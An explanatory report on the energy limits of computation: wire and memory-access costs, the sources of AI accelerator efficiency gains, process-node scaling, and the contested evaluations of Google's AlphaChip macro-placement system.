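Distance adds the most to energy use in memory access. Horowitz (2014), in *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*, compared the energy of arithmetic and memory access at 45 nanometres and 0.9 volts. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) restates his figures as 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules for a floating-point operation, 10 to 100 for reading from a cache (a memory on the processor chip), and 1,300 to 2,600 for reading 64 bits from separate memory chips. According to IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2015), the high energy use comes from carrying data between a memory's cells and the outside, while the cells themselves take little more energy to switch than logic does.

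Google engineers later updated the comparison to 7 nanometres. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, summarises their result. The energy needed for arithmetic had fallen by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, and for access to a small on-chip memory by 1.3 to 2.4, but the energy to drive a millimetre of wire had fallen by a factor of less than two. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a factor of 1.65 if capacitance per millimetre is constant and the voltage falls from 0.9 to about 0.7 volts. Wire energy fell only to the extent that voltage did, and voltage has nearly stopped falling.

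AI accelerators save some of this energy by using high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Lee and Bruck give 250 to 450 picojoules for 64 bits from HBM, compared with 1,300 for ordinary memory modules. The newest generation, HBM4, improves little on the previous one, HBM3E. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) uses a model built from experiments on real HBM2 chips to estimate that an HBM4 read takes 6.2 to 6.7 picojoules per bit at the standard's more cautious voltages. At the same data rate, HBM4 uses 4 to 10% less energy per bit than HBM3E, depending on the voltages. When each runs at its top speed, the saving is 0 to 6%. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a chip for reasoning models, cites a much lower 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3E. The two papers' figures probably cover different parts of the system,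 so the table gives a range.

| What happens to a 16-bit number | Energy (picojoules) | Compared with one operation |
|---|---|---|
| One floating-point operation | 0.15 | 1 |
| Travels 1 mm on the chip at 0.7 V | 0.8 | 5 |
| Travels across the chip | 10 | 60 |
| Arrives from high-bandwidth memory | 55–108 | 370–720 |
| Arrives from an ordinary memory module | 325 | 2,200 |

Lee and Bruck extrapolate the ratio of data movement to arithmetic and suggest it may reach 3,000 by 2030. That estimate deserves little weight because their current value of nearly 1,000 comes from comparing 32-bit arithmetic with ordinary memory modules, and the same calculation with HBM gives about 190 to 340. Still, the ratio will probably rise as long as arithmetic keeps improving faster than wires do.

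### What manufacturers are changing

Signals and power have traditionally shared the metal layers above the transistors. Power wires need to be wide because their resistance lowers the voltage that reaches the transistors. Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the underside of the wafer, where they can be thick, and leaves the top layers for signals. Intel reported in 2023 that a test chip gained about 6% in clock frequency this way, and it took the technique into production with its 18A process in 2025. TSMC has announced that its A16 process will be 8 to 10% faster than N2P at the same voltage, or use 15 to 20% less power at the same speed, though some of that gain may come from other changes. The factory has to thin the wafer almost down to the transistors and process both sides. Heat also escapes less easily because the transistors lie between two stacks of wiring.

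Researchers have long looked for a successor to copper, and *Interconnect Modeling and Analysis in the Nanometer Era* (Banerjee, Im and Srivastava, 2005) already outlined candidates. Ruthenium is now a leading candidate for the narrowest wires. In bulk it has about four times the resistivity of copper, but its electrons travel less than 10 nanometres between collisions, so narrowing the wire raises its resistivity less. It also needs little or no barrier. Even so, it can outperform copper only in very narrow wires. Factories can also etch ruthenium into lines and leave air between them. The air, rather than the metal, reduces the capacitance between lines, by up to 25% at pitches of 25 nanometres or less in research Intel reported in late 2024.

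Stacking circuits on top of each other replaces long horizontal wires with short vertical ones. *LLMET* (2026) models a gigabyte of memory on a 3-nanometre chip. A flat version built from SRAM, the usual on-chip memory, uses 2.42 picojoules per bit, largely because its wires have to span a very large area. A stacked version uses 0.77 picojoules, about a third as much, but it also has a different memory cell, so stacking alone may not account for the whole difference. Nobody has yet built such a chip at this scale.

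Vertical wires also use energy. In the model in *RPU*, a signal uses 0.148 picojoules per bit for each layer it crosses in a stack of memory chips. At 50 femtojoules per millimetre, that equals about 3 millimetres of ordinary wire on a logic chip, so this kind of stacking saves energy only where it replaces a longer route. The paper's proposed memory, a small and shallow stack, would need 1.45 picojoules per bit, 2.4 times less than HBM3E, at 1.8 times the price per gigabyte. Stacking also concentrates heat. Two layers of busy logic give off twice the heat through the same surface, which brings back the power density problem that ended the rise in clock speeds.

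Optical links avoid charging long wires, and the energy they use hardly depends on distance. Converting the signal at both ends takes energy, however, so optics is worthwhile between chips and racks but rarely within a chip. Jouppi and colleagues (2023) describe the first production use of optical circuit switches in a supercomputer, Google's TPU v4. The switches can rearrange the links between chips to suit the job. In 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip, and claimed 3.5 times better power efficiency than with plug-in modules. Much of that gain comes from removing centimetres of electrical wire between the chip and the optics.

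### What a designer can change

The foundry chooses the metal, the insulator and the thickness of each layer. A designer, human or AI, can move a wire to a thicker layer or make it wider where there is room, but can't change the resistance per millimetre of a wire of a given width on a given layer. The only other options are to make wires shorter and to use them less.

Magen and colleagues tested how much power better wiring alone could save. They modified an industrial routing program to give the most power-hungry connections the shortest paths and extra space, then reran it on five blocks of the Intel processor without moving any cells. They projected a saving of 14% of switching power for an average block, with no loss of speed or increase in area. Part of the saving comes from the gates that drive the wires, which can be smaller when the wires have less capacitance. Shorter paths alone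 could not have saved much more. Wires on the chip were about 30% longer than the theoretical minimum for their placement, so perfect routing would shorten them by 23%, which would save around 12% of the power if wires use half of it. Saving more requires moving the cells and blocks themselves, which AI layout tools also try to do better, and Magen and colleagues expected the largest remaining savings there.

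Better tools also save engineers' time. Ho, Mai and Horowitz explain that synthesis programs of their day chose gates before the gates had been placed, and estimated wire lengths from statistics on earlier designs. The estimates were good for most wires but badly wrong for a few long ones, and each of these errors could take an engineer days to fix. A chip with ten times as many blocks has ten times as many of these errors, so design teams would have to grow with the chip unless the software improved.

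Using wires less can save far more than rerouting them. A systolic array, the core of Google's AI chips, is a grid of multipliers that each pass data to their neighbour, so a whole row can use a number that was fetched once. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, describes a 256-by-256 grid that reuses each fetched value more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold. Another option is to move the computation to the data. Christian Jacobi explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam* that IBM builds an AI unit into its mainframe processors for this reason. But results vary a lot with the program. Lee and Bruck cite the company UPMEM, which puts small processors inside memory chips and claims a 20-fold gain in efficiency. A later evaluation on real UPMEM hardware found energy savings of 11 to 20%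 on some database operations and 58% higher energy use on others.

Reusing data can greatly reduce the energy a chip needs to run a language model. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up 16 gigabytes, according to *Exstill*, and a chip that serves one user has to read all of them for every token (roughly, every word) it produces. At 6.5 picojoules per bit, reading them takes 0.83 joules per token, compared with about 0.0024 joules for the arithmetic. If the chip serves 100 users at once, it can use each weight it reads for all of them, and the energy for reading weights falls to about 0.008 joules per token. The chip still has to read each user's conversation history separately.

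## Where the gains since 2005 have come from

The peak speed of Nvidia's AI chips rose about 5,000-fold between 2012 and 2024, despite the limits on voltage and wires. Better transistors account directly for only a small part of that increase. Most of it came from using less precise arithmetic and from using less energy on the operations that support the arithmetic. Several of these changes can be made only once.

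### How fast AI chips improve

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that AI chip performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66% a year. For each quarter, Epoch divides the total peak performance of the chips sold, across 24 models, by what buyers paid in constant 2025 dollars. It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both.

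The growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to one Nvidia generation, the H100 and H200. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the next generation, Blackwell, which took nearly 80% of spending by the last quarter of 2025. Three years with only one such switch are a weak guide to the long-run rate. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports a slower rate across chip generations, with performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or growing 32% a year.

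Prices also depend on bargaining power. The H100 did not change between 2023 and 2025, but its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, and after inflation it delivered 25% more performance per dollar. In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as the H100, partly because Epoch counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which does not include a margin like Nvidia's. If competition cut Nvidia's margin, performance per dollar would jump without any improvement in the chips.

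Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, estimated that energy efficiency grows 40% a year, doubling every two years. Epoch's newer overview also gives 40%, but this is inconsistent with its doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies 29% a year. According to the overview, Nvidia's 2024 B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as its 2020 A100, which is growth of 32% a year. Recent growth has therefore probably been closer to 30% than to 40%.

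### The number format changes the answer

A chip's advertised speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. A manufacturer can report a large gain by switching to a format with fewer bits, but only models that work in that format benefit.

The table compares three generations of Nvidia chips. The H100 figures come from *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a set of slides by Nvidia's chief scientist. The A100 figures come from his slides for a 2022 ACM talk. For Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 chip, the specifications come from Nvidia and the power figure comes from Hashrate Index.

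| Peak figures per package, without sparsity | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations (trillion per second) | 312 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit operations (trillion per second) | 624 | 2,000 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit operations (trillion per second) | 1,248 | not listed | 35,000 |
| Power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,800–2,300 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 2 | 3.4 | 19.2 |

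The improvement in energy efficiency from the H100 to Rubin can look like near-stagnation or very rapid progress, depending on which number formats are compared. Over four years, operations per joule rose 1.2- to 1.6-fold in 16-bit arithmetic (5–12% a year) and 2.7- to 3.4-fold in 8-bit arithmetic (28–36% a year). Comparing each chip in its narrowest listed format, 8 bits for the H100 and 4 for Rubin, gives a 5.3- to 6.8-fold increase (52–61% a year). Each range reflects Rubin's different power settings.

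Epoch's bit-weighted score removes only part of this effect. It would be neutral between number formats if halving the bits always doubled the speed. But Rubin is more than four times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, apparently because Nvidia used its extra silicon for the narrow formats. A developer who still needs 16 bits therefore gains much less speed than the rise in the score would imply.

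Sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros, makes comparisons harder still. Tom's Hardware reported Nvidia's claim in January 2026 that Rubin was five times as fast as Blackwell at running models, with 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. Nvidia's specification page marks the 50 as a sparse figure and gives 35 without sparsity. The claim implies 10 for Blackwell, while Dally's later slides list 20, presumably also with sparsity. Like for like, the gain is then 2.5-fold with sparsity and 3.5-fold without. (Nvidia also promised 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth in January, and the page now lists 19.2.)

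Speedups on real programs differ from increases in peak speed. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark, the H100 trained models up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had in its first entries two and a half years earlier. Over that period, better software alone had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. If both maximums come from the same test, the new chip itself made training about 2.7 times as fast. Its peak 16-bit speed was 3.2 times the A100's, and its power was 1.75 times the A100's.

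Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic. From the H100 to Rubin it rose 5.6-fold, compared with 8.75-fold for 8-bit operations. Narrower formats make up for some of this, because the same bandwidth carries twice as many 4-bit numbers as 8-bit ones.

### Dividing up a thousandfold gain

Dally's 2023 slides show the peak speed of a single Nvidia chip rising roughly a thousandfold in a decade, from 3.94 trillion operations per second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion with the H100. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to Blackwell, and Dally used the same factors in a talk at the National University of Singapore (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, 2026).

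| Source of the gain | To the H100 | To Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 16 | 32 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies in one package | – | 2 |
| All together | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Narrower number formats gave the largest gain. To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the energy grows roughly with the square of the width. Going from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8 cuts the energy by a factor of about 4 each time. Dally says that the step to 4 bits saves almost as much, but he counts it as only a factor of 2 in his total.

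A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so Nvidia had to choose them carefully. If they cover the full range of a model's weights, most of them represent large weights, which are rare. Cutting off the extremes adds some error for those weights but packs the 16 values more closely around zero, where most weights lie. At the best cut-off, 4 bits are almost as accurate as 6. Nvidia also gives each group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, so its 4-bit format takes 4.5 bits per number.

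Complex instructions save energy by spreading the overhead of each instruction over more arithmetic. At 45 nanometres, fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its operands takes about 30 picojoules, while a 16-bit multiply-add takes 1.5. A chip that issues one instruction per multiply-add uses 31.5 picojoules for each, 95% of it on overhead. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices, which takes 64 multiply-adds and 110 picojoules. With the same 30 picojoules of overhead, each multiply-add takes 2.2 picojoules, about 14 times less than before and close to Dally's figure of 12.5. He puts the overhead in current chips at about 11%, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by a factor of only about 1.1.

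The gain from sparsity depends on the people who train the model, who set two of every four weights to zero and retrain the others to compensate. The chip then skips the zeros. Models without this pattern don't benefit. Dally spent years trying to exploit irregular patterns of zeros, which would allow larger gains, and by his own account published several ideas that turned out to be bad.

Blackwell joins two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package, each about as large as a lithography machine can print. This doubles the speed per package but not the speed per watt or per unit of silicon. Nvidia plans to double the number of dies again. According to Lockwood, Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, will have four large dies and do 100 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, exactly twice as many as Rubin does with two.

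Dally's factors are rough. According to his slides, efficiency rose 1,250-fold over the 12 years, a quarter of the gain in speed, so power per package must have risen about fourfold. But his factors without the second die multiply to 2,400, nearly twice the efficiency gain they should explain. The difference may be because part of a chip's energy goes into memory and wires, where most of these changes help less.

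The gain from Blackwell to Rubin appears to have come mostly from higher power and a newer manufacturing process. Rubin does 3.5 times as many 4-bit operations without sparsity, with the same format width and number of dies. If Blackwell draws about 1,000 watts, Epoch's figure for a current AI chip, power rose 1.8- to 2.3-fold. Moving from a 4-nanometre to a 3-nanometre process adds a factor of about 1.5 at the savings TSMC claims, which leaves a factor of 1.0 to 1.3 for everything else. This estimate is crude and covers only one generation, but it is consistent with the idea that the easy changes to the arithmetic are mostly done.

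### What a new process node still adds

The table gives TSMC's advertised gains, as listed in AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*.

| Step | Power at the same speed | Speed at the same power | Chip density |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | −30% | +15% | not given |
| N5 to N3E (2023) | −34% | +18% | about 1.3× |
| N3E to N2 (2025) | −25 to −30% | +10 to 15% | 1.15× |
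| N2 to A14 (2028) | −25 to −30% | +10 to 15% | 1.2× |

A power saving of 25–30% raises efficiency by a factor of 1.33 to 1.43. With a new node about every two and a half years, efficiency grows 12–15% a year, about half of the total growth rate of 30%. Dally's threefold gain over 12 years is a similar 10% a year.

Density gains have slowed much more. The two steps after N3E together increase density by a factor of 1.38 over five years, and at that rate it would take about eleven years to double. TSMC calculates these figures for a chip that is half logic, 30% on-chip memory (SRAM) and 20% analogue circuits. TSMC claims in *An Innovation Pioneer* that logic density increases by more than 20% for A14.

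SRAM has held back the average gain in density. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives the area of one memory cell as 0.021 square micrometres in both N5 and N3, and about 0.0175 in N2, so two new generations made the memory only 20% denser. An SRAM cell has six transistors whose strengths have to match closely, which gets harder as they shrink. The slow progress is a problem for AI chips because keeping data on the chip is one of the best ways to avoid using energy to fetch it from distant memory. In TSMC's reference mix, halving the logic area and leaving the rest unchanged would shrink the whole chip by only a quarter.

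Wafers have also become more expensive. *Defying Moore* estimates that a 3-nanometre wafer costs 24% more than a 5-nanometre one and 2.6 times as much as a 12-nanometre one. The cost per transistor fell by 38% from 12 to 7 nanometres, but by only 4% from 5 to 3. SemiAnalysis likewise judged that TSMC's 3-nanometre generation increased density at best slightly more than wafer cost. Companies still move to new nodes to save power, but they can no longer expect transistors to become much cheaper.

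*Defying Moore* also models how much a new node speeds up whole AI programs. The model sorts a program's running time into work limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by latency, meaning delays that more arithmetic units can't hide. For large language models, it assigns 64% of the time to arithmetic, 26% to bandwidth and 10% to latency. Going from 12 to 3 nanometres makes the arithmetic up to 14.5 times faster, because more units fit on the chip and each runs faster. Latency-bound work speeds up by about 2.6 under a middle assumption, and the model gives bandwidth no gain. The total speed-up is

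1/(0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

The model gives a factor of only 1.45 from 7 to 3 nanometres. When the researchers used it to predict the speed-up from one Nvidia generation to the next on six benchmark programs, the prediction was accurate for one and too high for the other five. The model holds memory bandwidth fixed, which is a strong assumption because new chips usually come with faster memory. But that memory comes from separate chips and would also help a 12-nanometre design.

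### The accelerator wall

Designing a chip for one kind of computation was the industry's main response to the end of Dennard scaling. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) asked how much specialised chips had gained from better design and how much from better transistors. They collected datasheets for 1,612 ordinary processors and 1,001 graphics chips and built a model that predicts a chip's physical potential from its process node, size, clock frequency and power limit. They divided each chip's measured improvement over an earlier chip by the improvement the model predicts. The result, the chip specialisation return, is above 1 if the newer design makes better use of its transistors.

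Bitcoin-mining chips, which compute a single fixed function, became 510 times faster per unit of area between 2012 and 2016. Better transistors account for a factor of 307, leaving a factor of about 1.7 for design. This design factor, called the specialisation return, did not rise in the last two years of that period. The best video decoders published up to 2017 were up to 64 times faster than one from 2006 and up to 34 times more efficient, but their specialisation return was below 1. In five tests with popular games, graphics chips became 4 to 6 times faster over about six years, with specialisation returns of 0.95 to 1.44.

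These results seem to contradict Dally, who credits better transistors with a factor of only 3 out of 5,000. They differ partly because Dally measures a process's contribution by performance per watt, while Fuchs and Wentzlaff also count the additional transistors it provides. Tensor cores, Nvidia's matrix units, need many transistors, so the second method would count some of Dally's design gains as gains from the process.

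The applications also differ. A Bitcoin miner has to compute its function exactly, while a neural network still works when its designers replace 32-bit numbers with 4-bit ones or delete half the weights. Much of Dally's gain came from such changes to the computation. In a blog post for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff noted that deep learning was still improving by their measure when other fields had flattened.

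They argue that gains from specialisation will eventually reach a limit because there are only so many good ways to map a fixed computation onto a fixed number of transistors. Once engineers have found a near-optimal design, little improvement remains, and popular applications reach that point soonest because so many people work on them. The method understates the gains from specialisation in one respect, because the Bitcoin and video series begin with chips that were already specialised and so leave out the large first jump from a general processor, though that jump happens only once for each application.

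### How much is left

The computer architect John Hennessy judged in January 2026 that the first decade of specialised chips was nearly over and that engineers had made most of the easy gains. He thinks further progress will require new algorithms, models and architectures, as well as better manufacturing technology.

Number formats show the problem most clearly. Three halvings took AI arithmetic from 32 bits to 4, and only two more would bring it to 1. According to Epoch's overview, there is little or no room to go lower than today's formats. Dally disagrees, and said in Singapore that chips can use "quite a bit less than four bits". He pointed out that coding can store a value in less than one bit on average when some values are much more common than others. This would save memory and data movement, but a chip would still have to decode the values before calculating with them. He agreed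 that the next step would be harder than going from 32 bits to 16.

Nvidia's researchers built an accelerator in which the arithmetic circuits used 47% of the energy and most of the rest went into moving data. Even if the arithmetic used no energy, the chip would be slightly less than twice as efficient.

In his 2024 slides, however, Dally forecast another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, though he works for a company that sells the hardware. A test chip from his laboratory reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule on a 5-nanometre process, five to six times Rubin's peak without sparsity. The comparison favours the test chip because it ran at only 0.46 volts on inputs that were half zeros. At 0.153 square millimetres, it is also too small for the memory interfaces and links of a real product. The low voltage also slows the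 clock, so a company would need far more silicon to match Rubin's speed this way.

*Defying Moore* makes a stronger case for architecture. In simulation, its 12-nanometre design outperforms the 7-nanometre A100 and the 5-nanometre H100 on AI programs by dropping general-purpose features and moving data more efficiently. If a manufactured chip confirms this, current designs perform well below what their transistors allow. There may also be room to improve whole systems. Nvidia projects that Rubin racks will produce up to ten times more tokens per megawatt than Blackwell racks on one reasoning model, far more than the improvement in peak arithmetic per watt. The projection is for highly interactive use, where memory and the links between chips matter more than arithmetic.

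An online writer called Veedrac argued in late 2021 that transistor scaling was healthier than people thought and had a long way to go. In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac conceded that density had fallen below the earlier trend and that the 2021 essay should have recognised how critical the "SRAM wall" would be. The industry's roadmap had also delayed wires with a half-pitch of 8 nanometres from 2028 to 2033. Veedrac isn't sure whether the delay shows that scaling has plateaued or only that manufacturers found easier gains elsewhere, such as moving power wires to the back of the chip.

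Veedrac still expects memory to scale if it becomes the bottleneck, and notes that ordinary DRAM improved by about a factor of two per decade, more than the essay had predicted. However, there has been little news of most of the exotic memory technologies that looked promising in 2021, and Veedrac admits giving too little weight to how often new nanotechnologies fail.

The retrospective also revisits a forecast that Jacob Cannell made in the comments on the original essay. He gave a 65% chance that standard AI chips would do about ten times more operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. Veedrac, who had been more pessimistic, asked the AI model Claude to check the progress so far. Claude estimated a 2.9-fold gain in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, which would reach about eightfold by 2028 if the trend continues. Nobody seems to have checked that estimate, but 2.9-fold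 in four years is about 30% a year, the same rate implied by Epoch's comparison of the A100 and the B200.

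## AI that optimises layouts and circuits

An optimiser takes a circuit whose function and manufacturing process are already fixed and looks for an arrangement that is smaller or faster, or uses less power. It can therefore only remove inefficiencies left in the design. Google, Nvidia and the makers of design software all report that AI systems find inefficiencies that engineers miss. It is much less clear how much these systems improve on older software, and in the case of Google's AlphaChip this question has led to a long and bitter dispute.

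### Search, and learning from earlier searches

An optimiser needs a way to describe a design, a set of changes it can make, and a score. Simulated annealing, which dates from 1983, is the standard example. For a chip layout, one change might swap two components, flip one or move one to a free spot. The program keeps every change that improves the score. It also accepts a change that worsens the score by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the program runs. If T starts at 0.005, a change that worsens the score by 0.005 has a 37% chance of being accepted at first and practically none by the end. Accepting some bad changes early lets the program escape from layouts that no single change can improve.

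Annealing starts from scratch on every new chip. In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and it can apply what it learned on earlier chips to the next one. The case for AlphaChip depends largely on whether training on earlier chips helps.

### How AlphaChip places a block

A large chip has dozens of blocks, and engineers lay out each one separately. A block contains up to a few hundred macros (large ready-made components, mostly memories) and up to millions of standard cells (small logic gates). AlphaChip places the macros. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, Nature, 2021) describes the method.

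1. Software groups the standard cells into clusters, so that the network has to consider far fewer objects.
2. The network reads the list of connections, the positions of the macros placed so far and the identity of the next macro. It then gives each cell of a grid, up to 128 by 128, a probability. A filter removes positions that would break a hard limit on crowding or blocked areas.
3. The program puts the macro in one of the remaining positions and moves on to the next macro.
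4. When all the macros are in place, a conventional program positions the clusters by treating the connections roughly as springs.
5. The program calculates a reward and uses it to adjust the network, so that choices that led to good layouts become more likely. Then it starts again.

The reward is

R = −(wire length) − λ·(congestion) − γ·(density)

Wire length is estimated from the components' positions, because no wires exist yet. Congestion measures how much of the available wiring space the wires would need, density measures how crowded the components are, and λ and γ set their respective weights. The reward is zero at every step except the last, so the network has to learn which placements mattered from a single number for the whole sequence.

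Google's researchers trained the network for 48 hours on 20 blocks, then trained it further on each new block for up to six hours, using 16 graphics chips. They showed that using more blocks in the initial training gave better layouts. Without the further training, the network can produce a layout for a new block in under a second, but the layout is worse.

### What Google measured

The 2021 paper compares AlphaChip's layouts for five blocks of a Google TPU with those of human engineers using commercial tools and those of RePlAce, an academic placement program. It claims AlphaChip's layouts are "superior or comparable" to the engineers' on all key measures. AlphaChip's wires were 2 to 6% shorter than the engineers' on three blocks and 0.3% longer on the other two. Its slowest path came closer to the timing target on all five. Total area was 2.6% smaller and total power 3.8% lower, but most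 of that came from one block. Across the other four, the reductions were 0.3% and 0.9%. RePlAce produced shorter wires than AlphaChip on three blocks, but its slowest path had worse timing on every block. Design software estimated all these figures before the final routing of the wires.

Google then used the system in real chips. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) credits it with "superhuman" layouts in three TPU generations. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, AlphaChip's layouts had 3.2% shorter wires than human experts' layouts for 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, and 6.2% shorter wires for 25 blocks of Trillium, two generations later. If wires use about half of a block's switching power, as they did in the Intel processor that Magen and colleagues analysed, shortening them by 6.2% reduces that power by about 3%.

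The TPU team's decision to use the layouts is good evidence that they were at least competitive. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) recall that winning that team's trust took a long time, even after AlphaChip was ahead on the measurements. But the 6.2% was calculated from the layout files, not measured on silicon. To measure the gain on silicon, Google would have had to manufacture the same chip twice, once with each set of layouts, and it has not reported doing so.

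### The dispute over AlphaChip

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) take a much less favourable view of AlphaChip in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. In the first version, a conference paper from the University of California, San Diego, they tested AlphaChip on public designs and found that simulated annealing and commercial software generally did better.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, three of AlphaChip's creators, replied that the test had not used their method. The San Diego group had not first trained the network on other blocks. The three compared this to judging AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, by a version that had not been trained on any games. In their own experiment on Ariane, an open-source processor core, a network without this earlier training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. The test also used half as many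 graphics chips as the Nature paper, and 26 processes to generate trial layouts instead of 512. The San Diego group stopped training early on several designs, which were for 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, while Google works at 7 nanometres and below.

The San Diego group redid the study, and a peer-reviewed journal accepted the new version in December 2025. This time they started from the pre-trained network that Google released in August 2024, used 256 processes, trained for twice as long as Google's instructions suggest, and added 7-nanometre designs. One of these was Google's public test case, a version of Ariane with 133 macros. On that design, their AlphaChip run had a lower cost than Google's published run (0.761 compared with 0.787), which suggests that they ran the system properly.

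| Results on Google's public test case | Google's cost score (lower is better) | Estimated wire length (metres) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, with Google's practised network | 0.761 | 0.94 | 55 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 0.80 | 11 hours |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 0.946 | 0.75 | about 1 minute |
| RePlAce | 1.219 | 0.95 | about 2 minutes |
| Human expert | 1.126 | 0.93 | not given |

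Annealing scored slightly better than AlphaChip on AlphaChip's own measure, and its wires were 14% shorter. The commercial placer had the shortest wires despite a poor score, which is possible because wire length contributes little to the score. For Google's published layout, the score is the sum of 0.098 for wire length, half of 0.868 for congestion and half of 0.511 for density. Making every wire 10% shorter would improve the total by about 0.01, and so would cutting congestion by 2.3%. An optimiser that follows this score will therefore accept noticeably longer wires to relieve a little crowding. On the other designs, where Cheng and colleagues completed the routing, they could nearly always wire the commercial placer's layouts without rule violations, even though the score rated those layouts as congested.

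They ran larger tests on three processors, each in three manufacturing technologies, and measured the finished layouts with commercial software. Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, but AlphaChip did better on total timing violations in five (the paper's text gives six, but its table supports five). On the two larger processors, human experts did better than AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of six cases.

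The commercial placer beat AlphaChip on wire length in all nine cases, by 9 to 34%. It also beat the human experts every time, by 4 to 29%, so producing shorter wires than an engineer is less remarkable than "superhuman" suggests. However, the experts in this study spent less than 12 hours on each design, far less than a TPU team would. The layout with 34% less wire used only 5% less total power, and across the nine cases power ranged from 2% higher to 8% lower. The 3% estimate for Trillium may therefore be too high.

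At Cheng and colleagues' cloud prices, laying out one of the larger processors would cost about $2,100 with AlphaChip and $36 with annealing. Both amounts are trivial compared with the cost of a set of masks for a leading-edge chip, so a company would pay for AlphaChip if its layouts were better.

The San Diego group also tested whether the reward score predicts a layout's quality after routing. They took 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design, all with good scores, and compared their ranking by score with their ranking after routing. The rank correlation was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and 0.05 for the slowest path. For a randomly chosen pair of layouts, a correlation of 0.40 means that the one with the better score has shorter wires about 70% of the time. At 0.05, the one with the better score is faster about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Goldie and colleagues had responded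 to a similar finding in the first version that it excluded all layouts with poor scores, and that language models also learn from a noisy signal. Both points are fair, but most of an optimiser's work is choosing among good layouts, where this score gives little guidance on timing.

Pre-training on other blocks had mixed effects. In the new tests on Ariane, the pre-trained networks reached good layouts no sooner than one trained from scratch, contrary to what Google had reported. On a design four times as large, training from scratch failed while Google's pre-trained network succeeded, though simulated annealing still produced a better layout.

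These results don't settle how well AlphaChip works on TPUs, because the TPU blocks are secret and nobody outside Google can test it on them. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind study from May 2020 in which engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. They say standard licences prevent them from publishing a direct comparison with the vendors' tools. Google's network was pre-trained on TPU blocks, and Google recommends that other users pre-train on their own designs too, so AlphaChip could be better than commercial software on TPUs and worse on public processors.

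The two sides also disagree about how open the method is. Google released the code in 2022 and says another of its teams had reproduced the Nature results before the release. But the program that places the clusters and the one that calculates the score came only as compiled files, which the San Diego group had to reverse-engineer to study. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction published in a journal or at a conference. Goldie and colleagues complained that the San Diego group had not shared the circuit files behind its first results, despite more than ten requests. The group says all the data for the new study are public.

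In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) goes further and argues that errors in the Nature paper substantially undermine its integrity. He published a later version, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, in Communications of the ACM in November 2024. Markov relies on two evaluations, the first San Diego paper and an unpublished draft written inside Google. Goldie and colleagues object that he co-wrote the Google draft without disclosing it, that a Google committee found the draft's data did not support its claims, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. They reject his suggestions of misconduct as baseless. Goldie and colleagues also have an interest in the dispute because they invented AlphaChip. So does Kahng, who helped write RePlAce, one of the programs they claimed AlphaChip beat.

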